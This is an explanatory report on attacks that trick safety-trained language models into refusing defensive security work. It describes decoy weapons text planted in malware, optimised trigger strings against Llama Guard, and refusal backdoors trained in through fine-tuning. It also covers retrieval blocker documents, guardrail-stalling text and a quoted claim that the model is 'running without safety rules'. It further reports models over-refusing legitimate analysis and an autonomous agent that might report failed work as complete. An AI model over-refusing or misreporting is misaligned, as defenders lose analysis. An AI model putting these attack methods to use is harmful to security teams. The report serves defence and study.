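# Attacks that make safety-trained AI refuse defensive work

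## How a safety refusal becomes a denial of service

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to decline requests that look dangerous, like those for weapon-making instructions or working malicious software (malware). Security teams now use the same models to examine malware and investigate break-ins. An attacker can therefore put text where the defending model will read it, hoping that the model will decline the job and leave the attack unexamined. Making a system unavailable to the people who depend on it is called a denial of service. In this case, the security team loses the model's analysis even though the servers are still running.

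A refusal here means that a model or its provider declines a request on safety grounds, whether the model writes the refusal or a filter blocks the reply. An over-refusal is the refusal of a legitimate request. An induced refusal is an over-refusal that an attacker deliberately caused, and a planted trigger is the content the attacker left for the model to read.

### What language models do for defenders

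Larger companies and public bodies usually run a security operations centre, a team that watches their networks around the clock. Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani (2025), in *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers*, divide its work into detection, analysis and response. Sensors and firewalls raise alerts. Junior analysts triage them, deciding which are real and how urgent they are, and pass the serious ones to more experienced colleagues. Response means containing the intruder, removing whatever they left behind and restoring the affected systems. Analysts receive far more alerts than they can read, and most are false alarms, so a machine that reads quickly is appealing.

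Security teams vary widely in how far they have adopted language models. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, held between January 2025 and April 2026, and collects 15 uses for the models. Practitioners were happiest with report writing and summaries of threat intelligence. One team had gone further and run a model over more than 300 emails that its spam filter had missed. The security chief of a company with over 150,000 employees had also automated the triage of alerts in which one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. Only a few participants considered using models for malware analysis, and they doubted that a model could untangle deliberately scrambled code.

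Software developers seem less doubtful. Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, reports that many teams have a model check a suspicious package (a bundle of reusable code from a public library) before they trust it, because models are good at reading scrambled code.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) lists routine defensive tasks: taking malware apart, studying exploits to judge how far the damage could spread, disabling the mechanisms that let an intruder return, and scanning one's own networks for weaknesses. All of this work puts attack material in front of the model, and attackers do much the same things with the same tools and vocabulary.

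*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a typical pipeline, which extracts the readable text from a suspect file and sends it to a model along with the defender's question. The model has no reliable way to tell the two apart. This allows prompt injection, which is text inside the material being processed that a model treats as an instruction or request. Any file, log, web page or message that an attacker may have written is therefore untrusted content.

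### Two ways for a safeguard to be wrong

Training can make a model refuse unsafe requests. A provider can also run a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens the main model's inputs or outputs and can block either. Both kinds of safeguard sort requests into safe and unsafe, and both make mistakes. They let some unsafe requests through (false negatives) and block some safe ones (false positives).

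Jailbreaks get forbidden answers out of a chatbot by exploiting its safeguard's false negatives. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, built attacks that exploit false positives instead. They write the safeguard as a function $f$, with $f(m)=1$ when it flags a request $m$ as unsafe and $f(m)=0$ otherwise. In their attacks on prompts, the attacker alters part of a request that scores 0 so that it scores 1, although the user still wants the same harmless thing.

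The notation carries over to a malware scanner. Let $q$ be the analyst's question and $x$ the suspect file, which the attacker writes. The request is the two joined, $q \oplus x$. If $f(q \oplus x)=0$, the attacker looks for a variant $x'$ that runs exactly as before but gives $f(q \oplus x')=1$. The attacker can easily make this change in text that the computer ignores when it runs the program, such as a programmer's comment.

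The term "false positive" can be confusing here because security teams also use it for an alert about something harmless. If the safeguard wrongly treats the analyst's request as dangerous (a false positive), it can cause the scanner to miss the malware (a false negative).

Inducing a refusal is easy to confuse with the more familiar kind of prompt injection against scanners, in which the attacker wants a clean verdict. Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) covers scripts that attempt this with comments describing the code as benign. An attacker who induces a refusal only needs the model to return no verdict, so the attack can work without misleading the model about the file.

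The other related attack exhausts a service's resources. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) describes attackers flooding a model with complex queries until it slows down or fails, and recommends limiting how many requests each user may send. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) treats endless-output and infinite-loop attacks separately from the attack on safeguards. An induced refusal needs only one request of ordinary size, so request limits won't stop it, and a dashboard that tracks load and response times may show nothing wrong. Some attacks are hybrids, such as exhaustion attacks delivered inside a file. The security company ESET mentions a package whose main file repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before the malicious part.

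### Three forms of the attack

In the crudest form of the attack, the attacker adds an unrelated passage on a prohibited subject, such as weapons, to an ordinary piece of malware. ESET found a decoy request about nuclear weapons in a script used against a target in Ukraine, and classes the technique as a very simple attempt at prompt injection. That label fits when the main model misreads the decoy as a user's request. It fits less well when a safeguard classifier blocks the file, because the classifier only has to flag the passage as prohibited content, not mistake it for an instruction. Cohen points out that a safeguard that evaluates the whole input at once will react to the passage anywhere in the file. Putting the passage at the top helps the attacker mainly against tools that read a file in order and stop at the first problem.

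A second form needs no decoy, because the attack material itself triggers the refusal. In the notation above, $f(q \oplus x)=1$ from the outset. Explaining how a piece of malware survives a restart is close to explaining how to write malware that does so. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined prompts that students had written while defending live systems in a competition, and tried to predict which ones three models from 2024 would refuse. Suspicious words and claims of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance, but a numerical representation of each prompt's overall meaning predicted them well. So defenders probably can't prevent refusals by avoiding a few words, at least with models of that generation. Nobody in the competition was trying to cause refusals, so these were over-refusals rather than induced ones, but they show that the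 weakness exists. An attacker who noticed it could choose tools and techniques that models are reluctant to discuss, and would get the protection without adding any text.

In the third form, the attacker tries to cause delay. In many defensive systems, a model that will not decide on an item hands it to a person or another system. ESET suggests that attackers could steer AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) towards actions that need human review, and benefit from the wait. Cisco Talos' *Sorry, I can't help with that* makes a similar point about refusals in automated investigations. These should be flagged for a person, but that takes time, which the attacker can use to finish the attack.

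A majority of the practitioners whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to humans. That is reasonable when a missed attack does far more harm than a wasted quarter of an hour, but it also lets anyone who can easily create doubt waste analysts' time. The evidence for this form of attack is the weakest of the three, since ESET describes a possibility and Cisco Talos makes an argument, but neither reports a measured case.

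Some attacks are borderline cases. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes malware containing 38 fake system messages, about problems such as expired credentials and full disks, meant to make a model analysing it abort, truncate or refuse the work. If the model stops because the session appears broken, the defender still loses the analysis, but no safety rule was involved, so changing the safeguards would not help.

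### One file, from upload to refusal

In an invented case, an attacker has hijacked a small code library that formats dates. The new version contains a script that runs on installation and downloads a password stealer. A comment block above the script discusses a prohibited weapons topic and has no effect on the code. A company's build system requests the update.

1. The company's package gateway holds the new version and sends it to a scanner.
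2. The scanner assembles a request. First comes a standing instruction to examine the file and report whether it is malicious, then the text of the file.
3. The request reaches the model provider, where a safeguard classifier screens it. If the comment block pushes the score over the threshold, the provider blocks the request and the main model never processes a line of the code.
4. If the request gets through, the main model starts on its answer. It may decline because the comment resembles something its training taught it to decline. Or it may get partway through a correct analysis before an output filter cuts it off. Cohen watched this happen with a real sample: the emerging answer had already noted the suspicious code and the planted text when a flat refusal replaced it.
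5. The scanner expected a verdict. It gets a refusal message, or an empty reply with an error code.

Nobody has been harmed yet, because the gateway is still holding the package that contains the password stealer. A few lines of ordinary code in the scanner determine what happens next, and whoever wrote them may well not have considered refusals.

If the code searches the reply for the word "malicious" and records "no findings" when the word is absent, the gateway releases the package and the stealer runs. This is called failing open, which means letting an item through when the check on it does not finish. Cohen identifies the real flaw as treating "no answer" as "nothing found". If the gateway instead holds every package that has no verdict (failing closed), it keeps the stealer out but also blocks the update, and an attacker who can submit many such packages can delay the company's work.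 If the scanner escalates to a person, the outcome depends on how long the queue is and how tired the person is.

The company may instead run conventional checks alongside the model. An installation script in a library that only formats dates is suspicious regardless of the model's output. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) notes of a real sample that pattern-matching rules and behavioural checks still work, and that the trick mainly threatens simple systems that put the model first. The same refusal can therefore lead to stolen passwords or just a few seconds of extra computing, depending on whether the company runs these other checks.

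### What the attacker needs

The attacker must control some of what the model reads. This was the hard part in the prompt attacks that Zhang and colleagues studied, because the attacker had to tamper with the prompt template on the user's machine, for instance by exploiting a software flaw or tricking the user into installing a malicious template. Malware analysis removes that obstacle because the defender deliberately gives the attacker's file to the model. Phishing emails and log entries that record what an outsider typed also carry the attacker's text to the model.

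The attacker must also be able to predict roughly what the model will refuse. Anyone can guess that a commercial model will refuse certain weapons topics, and anyone with an account can test the guess. An attacker with full access to a safeguard's parameters can do much better. Zhang and colleagues used such access to Llama Guard 3, a safeguard classifier that anyone can download, to generate strings of about 30 characters that made it block over 97% of user requests.

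Attackers have much less certainty against real pipelines. Fetterman tracked four malware families that carry text aimed at the AI models that analyse malware, and found that the best techniques shifted the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That figure includes attempts to mislead the model as well as attempts to stop it. Providers also adjust their safeguards, so a trigger that works now may not work next month. Still, adding a comment takes so little effort that a one-in-three chance of success is worthwhile for the attacker. Fetterman notes that the text has to be in plain language for the model to read it, so defenders can search for it.

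Finally, the defender has to rely on the model's answer. Most practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues insisted on human checks, and a majority rejected language models for core decisions such as detection. For such a team, an induced refusal means going back to manual work. That delay is still harmful during a live incident, and Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* treats it as the main harm. It cites Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, whose cloud model refused a forensic request during a break-in in July 2026.

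But reliance tends to grow. The same practitioners rated over-reliance the most serious risk in almost every interview. One manager said that people skip the review once because the tool has been working fine, then skip it again, until the model is making decisions and nobody has noticed. A person who meets a refusal can rephrase the question or open the file, but Campbell and colleagues warn that a fully autonomous agent may fail at that step and report the task as complete.

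## Finding where in a defensive system a refusal can be triggered

Before an analyst gets an answer, the request passes through several components that can refuse it, some belonging to the provider and some to the security team. An attacker can reach these components by several routes, the most obvious of which is the file under analysis.

### The layers that can refuse

The main model reads everything the calling software puts in its context window: the standing instructions, the analyst's question, the suspect file, any fetched documents and the earlier turns of the conversation. If its training leads it to decline, it writes the refusal as ordinary prose. The software processes this as a successful reply because it comes with no error.

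Refusals are hard to recognise automatically. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) built attacks that stop models from answering, and compared the meaning of each reply with that of a standard refusal. Llama 2 declined to say how many seasons a television series had, but it discussed the series at length, so its reply scored 0.78 for similarity to the normal answer and only 0.34 for similarity to the refusal. Partial refusals, in which a model objects but still helps a little, are even harder to classify. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) had three judge models sort replies to political prompts into complete refusals, partial refusals, answers and failures. On the replies of one small model, each judge matched the majority label only 78 to 86% of the time.

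The main model keeps no memory between requests, so its refusal of one file doesn't affect the next if the software starts a new conversation for each file. But chat tools and agents usually resend the whole conversation at every turn, so a planted trigger stays in the model's input until someone removes it. An analyst who only rephrases the question may get the same refusal again.

A safeguard classifier reads whatever the operator passes to it, which may be the latest message, the full conversation or the main model's reply as it is generated. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 received a conversation and a list of 14 prohibited categories, and returned either "safe" or "unsafe" with a code for the category. The software around the classifier can turn that verdict into an error or a status field, which is much easier to detect than a prose refusal. For example, Shafran and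 colleagues could tell why Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to say where *Sex and the City* takes place because the refusal came with the name of the filter for sexually explicit content.

The category can mislead, however. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a planted string made Llama Guard 3 flag a logic puzzle about assigning seven employees to departments and return the code for child exploitation. An analyst who received that code for a log file would have little idea which part of the request had caused it. As with the main model, a trigger in one request does not affect later ones if the classifier judges each request separately, but a classifier that rereads the conversation will process the trigger again.

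Some providers send a request that looks risky to a weaker model instead of blocking it. The software gets a real answer, so nothing looks like a refusal, but the answer may miss something that the stronger model would have caught. The team can notice this only if the response identifies the model that produced it and the software records that. Depending on the provider, the downgrade lasts for that request or for the whole session.

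A provider can also restrict or suspend an account after a series of flagged requests, which affects every later request, however harmless. An attacker could exploit this against teams that scan malware in bulk by putting triggers in many files, so that scanning them repeatedly flags the team's account. This is an inference from how account enforcement works, but it should concern a team that uses one account for all its tools.

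Developers also need to check that their software can handle a refusal, and a provider can help by publishing a fixed string that always causes one. An attacker could plant that string in content the model will read, without having to guess what triggers a refusal. The team could easily defend against this by searching untrusted content for the exact string before the model reads it. Anyone who runs a model on untrusted content should therefore check the provider's documentation for a test string.

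### Why harmless material looks dangerous to a model

Safety training pairs harmful requests with refusals, but it doesn't mark which words made a request harmful, and most of the words are harmless. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces over-refusal to this. For example, a request to make a harmful video also contains a phrase asking for help and the ordinary act of making a video, and the model can learn to associate both with refusing. The paper calls these harmless cues refusal triggers. In the model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to these triggers than the harmless requests it answered.

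A single word can be enough to trigger a refusal. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gives the example of "kill", which is a problem for security work because administrators routinely kill processes. It also reports that over-refusal tends to rise as models get better at refusing harmful requests. This trade-off doesn't seem inevitable, since the paper's training method left over-refusal unchanged or slightly lower on every model tested except Gemma 2 2B, where it rose slightly. Campbell and colleagues found that keywords predict refusals poorly, but keywords can still matter if the model reacts to how close a request is in meaning to things it learned to refuse, since a keyword is one way to bring a request closer.

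Researchers can partly observe this closeness. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, and researchers can treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) identified a direction in that space that separated requests a model refused from requests it answered. Erasing the direction made open-weight chat models stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

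Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, used the idea to compare ways of inducing refusals. They averaged the activations for refused and answered prompts and took the difference as a direction $v$ of length 1. For a new prompt with activations $h$, measured at the last token (a word or piece of a word), the score is

$$p = (h - \bar{h}_0)\cdot v,$$

where $\bar{h}_0$ is the average for prompts that the model neither clearly refuses nor clearly answers. A higher $p$ means that the prompt looks more like one the model refuses. They then rescaled the scores for each model, using 300 harmless and 100 harmful prompts, so that zero marked the boundary between the two groups.

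On Llama 3 8B, a model from 2024, documents containing a blunt prohibited instruction pushed many prompts up to or past the boundary. On the more capable of the five models tested, prompts with the same documents stayed closer to the harmless side. Documents describing an invented risk connected to the user's question pushed prompts over the boundary on all five models.

Describing refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Li and colleagues describe the feature more loosely as low-dimensional, and their scores show only that certain prompts resemble refused ones inside the model. The evidence that the direction causes refusals comes from experiments like those of Arditi and colleagues, who changed a model's activations and saw its behaviour change. Both groups needed access to the model's internals, so neither could examine a commercial model such as GPT-5.2.

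Models also confuse mentioning a thing with asking for it. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier research in which content moderation models mislabelled counterspeech, which repeats abusive language to answer it. Nearly all defensive analysis likewise consists of quoting an attacker's commands to find out what they did. Reframing the request may not help. Yadav and colleagues tried a jailbreak technique that draws the model into a hypothetical scenario without constraints, and it raised the refusal rate on their political prompts.

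### Tampering with the prompt template

Most applications wrap each question in a prompt template, which is stored text with standing instructions and a gap for the user's input. An attacker who changes the template changes every request that uses it. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Michigan studied this route in the most detail. They considered one attacker who knows the safeguard's parameters and another who can only send it prompts and watch the replies. Both can edit the template but can't tamper with the server. They also considered attackers who corrupt the model itself through training.

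The attacker with full access searches for a string $a$ that minimises

$$L(a)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m\in M}\mathrm{CE}\big(f(m\oplus a),\,t\big)+w_1\,\mathrm{len}(a)^2+w_2\,\mathrm{sim}(a,a_0).$$

$M$ is a sample of harmless prompts and $t$ is the reply that signals a block, such as "unsafe". The cross-entropy term CE shrinks as the safeguard becomes more likely to give that reply. The second term penalises long strings, and the third penalises similarity to $a_0$, the openly harmful sentence from which the search starts. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how much each penalty counts. The program repeatedly swaps and deletes pieces of the string and keeps the version with the lowest score. The resulting string still triggers the safeguard, but someone glancing at the template may see only a few odd words. In a comparison on Llama Guard 3, the length penalty and deletions cut the average string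 from 179 characters to 40. An attacker without access to the parameters runs a cruder search that scores each string by how many sample prompts it blocks.

The harmless prompts were general questions, programming tasks, maths problems, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of these prompts that each safeguard blocked, averaged over 20 runs of the attack. In these runs, the search could use any characters, and the string had to work across all the tasks.

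| Safeguard | Attacker's access | String at the end | String at the start | String at a random point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | Full | 96.3 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Full | 97.2 | 92.3 | 79.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Full | 98.8 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | Full | 99.9 | 99.8 | 94.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Queries only | 85.1 | 86.6 | 51.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | Queries only | 52.7 | 28.7 | 15.5 |
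| GPT-4o | Queries only | 15.5 | 12.7 | 12.0 |

Llama Guard became easier to attack with each version. Its developers were presumably trying to catch more harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues argue that developers pay too little attention to false positives that attackers cause on purpose. Banning a list of toxic words from the attacker's string made little difference to Llama Guard 3, which still blocked 97.6% of prompts when the string was added at the end.

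The block rates for GPT-4o are far lower. Strings built against Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of prompts on GPT-4o, compared with 65.8% on the closely related Llama Guard 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models are less affected by nonsense text, which is an odd explanation for GPT-4o because it doesn't normally write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. A simpler explanation is that the attacker had much less information. On Llama Guard 3, where they tested attacks with and without access to the parameters, the block rate was 18% lower on average without access.

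The high rates probably overstate the danger to a malware scanner. The attack worked best on short prompts, typically general questions of under 300 characters, and less well on programming and logic tasks of over 1,000 characters. A suspect file can be much longer. Most rates are also lower in the random-position column, which is the closest match for text buried in a file.

An attacker with full access to the model is realistic, though, when a team runs an open-weight classifier on its own machines, because anyone can download the same parameters. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the attack on AnythingLLM, a framework for building applications on language models. A public database listed 46 vulnerabilities in AnythingLLM, most involving unauthorised access to files, which an attacker would need to edit a template. With the string planted in the template, Llama Guard 3 blocked almost every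 request.

Zhang and colleagues tried two defences against the attacks with full access. One randomly alters the request before the safeguard reads it, in the hope of breaking a fragile attack string. The other adds a protective prompt found by optimisation. The defences reduced the attack's success to around 40%, but they also made the safeguards too inaccurate to use. On ordinary traffic, the safeguards then caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Protecting the template is more practical. Zhang and colleagues recommend standard precautions against software flaws and phishing, and a manual check of the pipeline when many requests start to fail. Submitting a file known to be harmless is a good test, because a tampered template will probably cause the safeguard to refuse that too.

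### Corrupting the model through its training data

Customers can fine-tune a provider's model, which means training it further on their own examples. An attacker who supplies some of those examples can teach the model to refuse. Zhang and colleagues did this to two OpenAI models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. After training on 10 examples that each paired a harmless question with a refusal, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of harmless test prompts.

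In a second version, they planted a backdoor, a hidden rule that takes effect only when a chosen phrase appears. In the 20 examples they used, the model answered normally unless the question included the phrase. GPT-3.5 then refused 77.8% of harmless prompts that contained it. The phrase was a bland instruction like those in many templates, so a reviewer would have no reason to suspect it.

GPT-4o was much less affected, refusing 2.3% of prompts after the simple attack and 12.5% with the backdoor. At those rates, the attack would disrupt a service but not shut it down. The paper's introduction says that 20 examples can make ChatGPT deny 78% of prompts, but that figure holds only for GPT-3.5 with the trigger phrase present.

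The attacker needs an insider, a compromised fine-tuning service or a dataset that the victim downloads and trusts. A security team could also do the damage itself by fine-tuning a model on its own past cases, if some of those records contain refusals of legitimate questions. Such records have the same form as the poisoned examples. Filtering refusals out of the training data would address both problems, but it would also remove any refusals that were justified. Either problem would show up as a rise in refusals after a model update.

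### Documents that stop a retrieval system from answering

Many tools search a collection of documents and give the model the best matches for a question, a design called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A security team might use RAG to search old incident reports, threat intelligence or logs. Shafran and colleagues list a company's network logs as one collection that an adversary may be able to write to. They showed that adding a single document, which they call a blocker, can stop the system from answering a chosen question, even when most of the other documents retrieved are sound.

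Their attacker doesn't know which model the system uses. He can insert and edit one document of his own, send the system questions and read its replies. He also knows the exact wording of the question he wants to block. Knowing the exact wording is a strong assumption for casual use, but a fair one when the questions are built into the software, as they often are in automated triage tools.

The blocker document has two parts. The first repeats the target question so that the search finds it. The second starts as filler, and the attacker's program changes it one token at a time, keeping whichever change brings the system's reply closest to a chosen refusal. That refusal may cite missing information, safety or the risk of a misleading answer. The search retrieved the blocker for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for an unrelated one. Blockers prevented the system from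 answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered, across six open-weight models, two sets of questions and two search methods.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024, and a blocker made for one rarely worked on another, succeeding between 0 and 19% of the time. Shafran and colleagues also attacked three commercial models of the time directly, using only ten questions on each. They blocked 10% of the questions on GPT-4o and 30% on both GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They found that models that scored higher on a standard safety benchmark tended to be easier to block, which fits an attack that relies partly on the model refusing to answer.

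Li and colleagues removed the need to probe the target. Their attacking model writes a document that links the subject of the question to an invented risk, such as a legal restriction or a physical danger. It tries the document on a stand-in system, revises it until the stand-in refuses, and then plants it in the real system. The document contains no instruction to refuse. Li and colleagues tested nine target models on 600 ordinary questions and compared their documents with older attacks. The percentages below are for one of the three question sets. The last column shows what remained after new documents were screened by Prompt Guard, a small Meta classifier built to detect injected instructions.

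| What the planted document contains | Llama 3 8B | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised filler, as in Shafran and colleagues' attack | 63.7 | 21.5 | 5.0 |
| An instruction on an unrelated prohibited subject | 74.8 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| A safety warning that tells the model to refuse | 40.8 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| An invented risk tied to the question | 61.6 | 76.3 | 73.1 |

An unrelated prohibited instruction, the trick most like the decoys that attackers have put in malware, had almost no effect on GPT-5.2. A scanner may react differently, because it may sit behind a separate classifier and its input is already suspicious. Still, a trick that stopped a 2024 model may not stop a current one. The invented risk worked better on GPT-5.2 than on the old model, and reached 94.5% on another set of questions.

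The success rates include any reply in which the model declined or indicated that it couldn't answer. Shafran and colleagues counted in a similar way. Some of the blocked answers were therefore admissions of ignorance, which changes to a model's safety training might not fix, though the user still gets no answer. Neither study included questions about malware or intrusions, so the rates for security questions could be higher or lower.

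Documents built against one model often worked on others. Those built against Llama 3 8B, which anyone can download, blocked 83.3% of questions on GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues attribute this to the similar safety rules that different companies train into their models. To test this, they compared nine models on 330 cases in which the system had retrieved the planted document, and found that the models tended to fail on the same ones. A single shared pattern accounted for 36.6% of the variation in outcomes, well above what chance would produce. Most of the variation remains unexplained, so a second model from another company will sometimes answer where the first refused, but less often than if their failures were independent.

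The defences did little to stop the attack. Rewording each question before searching cut the attack's success rate from 68.5% to 43.8% on one set of questions but had almost no effect on the other two. A fake-news filter helped on two of the three sets. Having a model check whether each refusal was justified lowered the rate by less than three percentage points on every set, because the planted document supplied a plausible reason for refusing. Some filters made the attack slightly more successful by removing sound documents and leaving the harmful one.

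### Guardrails that stall instead of refusing

An agent that can run commands often has a guardrail, another model that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) names OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code as commercial agents that use a guardrail to approve actions automatically. The guardrail reads the agent's whole history, including the web pages, files and messages the agent has collected, so untrusted content reaches the guardrail without anyone tampering with a template or a database.

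Zhou and colleagues planted text that imitated the structure of a safety analysis. The guardrail treated it as part of its own task and kept analysing. Text developed against one open-weight guardrail also worked on eight other models, including Claude, GPT and Gemini, and made them produce 13 to 63 times as much output as usual. In complete agent systems, the delay reached 148 times the normal wait. When several agents shared a guardrail, one poisoned document could delay them all.

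This is almost entirely a study of delay, in which the guardrail hasn't declined anything because it hasn't finished its check. The attack resembles a refusal only when the operator limits the length of the guardrail's output. If the system fails closed at the limit, it blocks a legitimate action that nobody has judged unsafe, and if it fails open, the action goes ahead unchecked. Either outcome could be serious for an agent investigating a break-in. As with the fake system messages in the Gaslight malware, a more permissive safety policy wouldn't help. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable guardrails could be worse affected because they followed the planted structure more faithfully.

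### Matching symptoms to causes

The pattern of failures is often more informative than the wording of any one refusal. A team can narrow down the cause by sending a harmless request and by retrying the failed request in a fresh conversation and from a second account.

| Layer | Route in | Access the attacker needs | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model's training | Analysed file, email or log entry | Ability to send or leave content that the team will examine | A refusal in ordinary prose, with no error; other items work normally |
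| Main model's training | Document in a searchable collection | Ability to add one document, and a good guess at the question | Certain questions go unanswered, sometimes for a plausible reason, while others work |
| Main model's training | Poisoned fine-tuning examples | Influence over the training data or the fine-tuning service | Refusals rise after a model update, perhaps only when a certain phrase is present |
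| Input classifier | Analysed file or other untrusted content | Ability to send or leave content | An error, status code or empty reply, sometimes with a misleading category |
| Input classifier | Altered prompt template | Ability to edit the client's files, or a user who installs a malicious template | Nearly every request fails, including known harmless ones |
| Output classifier | Content that the main model repeats or explains | Ability to send or leave content | An answer that starts normally and then stops or disappears |
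| Model or classifier that recognises a test string | Any untrusted content | Knowledge of a string that the provider has published | A refusal that recurs whenever the exact string is present |
| Rerouting to a weaker model | Any content that looks risky to the provider | Ability to send or leave content | A shallower answer, possibly with a different model name in the response |
| Action against the account | Many flagged items over time | Ability to get a large number of items scanned | All requests fail, whatever they contain, while another account still works |
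| Agent guardrail | Web page, code repository or message that the agent reads | Ability to place text where the agent will look | Long delays and timeouts, then blocked actions if the system fails closed |

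## Testing whether text planted in malware makes the analysing model refuse

In at least two campaigns in 2026, attackers used the most direct form of this attack, planting text in the malware itself to make the analysing model refuse. The planted text is easy to document because anyone who has the malware can read it. It is much harder to find out whether the text ever stopped a scanner in real use, because a scanner that records an unread file as clean gives no sign that anything went wrong.

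### Weapons text in real malware

In June 2026, attackers uploaded a wave of malicious packages to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public library of Python code. Security companies call the wave Hades. The security company Socket analysed it that month in *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers*, and counted 60 malicious releases across 37 PyPI packages in the wider campaign. Some were hijacked versions of real research tools, and others had names similar to those of popular packages. The attackers built the malicious releases to run a JavaScript program that steals cloud keys, access tokens and the credentials that developers use to publish code.

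The JavaScript file opens with a 99-line comment, and the malicious code starts on line 101, according to an unsigned blog post, *A JavaScript Comment That Made AI Security Scanners Give Up on Analysis* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that the comment contains a statement that the model is running without safety rules, followed by a request for help with biological and nuclear weapons. Socket concluded that the attackers wrote the comment for AI tools, and that it can cause a refusal in a weak pipeline that passes the start of a file to a model without marking it as untrusted. Schneier on Security reposted Socket's passage, including its verdict that the trick mainly threatens systems that put the model first. OSV's *Malicious code in pyphetools (PyPI)* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also records the weapons-related text and the same apparent purpose.

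StepSecurity, another security company, analysed packages from the same campaign but reported that the text tells the model to ignore the code below, classify the package as verified clean and write a reassuring report. The malicious file has the same name in both accounts, so this is probably not a separate case. Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* lists fingerprints for two versions of the file, so StepSecurity and Socket may have read different versions. They may instead have emphasised different parts of one comment, since Socket also mentions fake system instructions.

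The two descriptions imply different attacks, because only the weapons text is meant to cause a refusal. In June 2025, Check Point, also a security company, had already reported malware containing a request for a clean verdict. Zscaler lists both refusals and false clean verdicts, but marks only the false clean verdicts as observed. It names no scanner that followed the instruction, so "observed" refers only to the instruction's presence in the file.

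ESET's script with a decoy request about nuclear weapons came to light in September 2026. ESET named the decoy comment GuardBreaker and attributes the script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group. The script installs MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group is known to use. In other recent attacks, the group checked whether the victim's machine was running well-known analysis tools, so it was plausibly targeting analysts here too. But ESET infers the comment's purpose from its content and reports no test of whether a scanner would refuse the file.

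None of these four companies identifies a scanner that refused to analyse one of the files, or a victim whose scanner let the malware in because it refused. Some coverage goes further than the evidence. The headline in Tom's Hardware says that the weapons text stops scans before they reach the payload, but the article says only that it might. The unsigned blog post says that scanners gave up but shows no test. It cites an experiment by the Pangea team at the security company CrowdStrike, but the planted text in that experiment made a Google coding tool disregard the malicious intent of some code, rather than refuse to analyse it. By contrast, WinBuzzer's *PyPI Malware Wave Exposes Weak AI Malware Scanner Boundary* (2026) warns readers not to treat the weapons text as proof that AI scanners fail.

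At least one defence worked against Hades. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* reports that the company quarantined six packages within 30 minutes of their publication. The attackers had uploaded them with a JavaScript tool, which is very unusual for Python packages and revealed the attack without anyone reading the code. Socket published its AI scanner's correct analysis of a package from the campaign, but that package didn't include the JavaScript file, so the scanner wasn't exposed to the comment.

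Cohen's trial, described earlier, is still the best evidence that planted text can work on a real sample. In that trial, a flat refusal replaced a correct analysis already under way. Security teams need controlled tests to learn how often this would happen and whether it would happen with their own model, because a single trial can't establish either.

### Harmless code with alarming additions

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 between 22 March and 5 April 2026, mainly to see whether misleading names in obfuscated (deliberately scrambled) code survive when a model unscrambles it. Refusals were a side result. Most of his test files started from the same harmless program, which draws a network of points as if springs connected them. He added different kinds of content to see how the model's response changed.

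In the first, exploratory phase, he ran 28 tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can open files and run commands. He ran each condition once and judged the result himself. In the second phase, he sent files directly to the model through Anthropic's programming interface (API), without tools, and ran each condition at least three times. That phase had 192 runs, nine of them on a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

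The exploratory tests included text that does nothing when the program runs: wrong comments, legal threats, weapons-related text and combinations of these. The model continued the analysis in all seven tests, treating the added text as dead code or prompt injection. This text is the closest match to the comments in Hades and GuardBreaker, and the results suggest that a crude decoy may fail against a capable model.

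However, the index of experiments lists only two files with weapons text, one with that text alone and one with every kind of addition. The program around the text was harmless. The same text above a credential stealer would give a model more grounds to refuse, as it would a safeguard classifier that scores the whole file at once.

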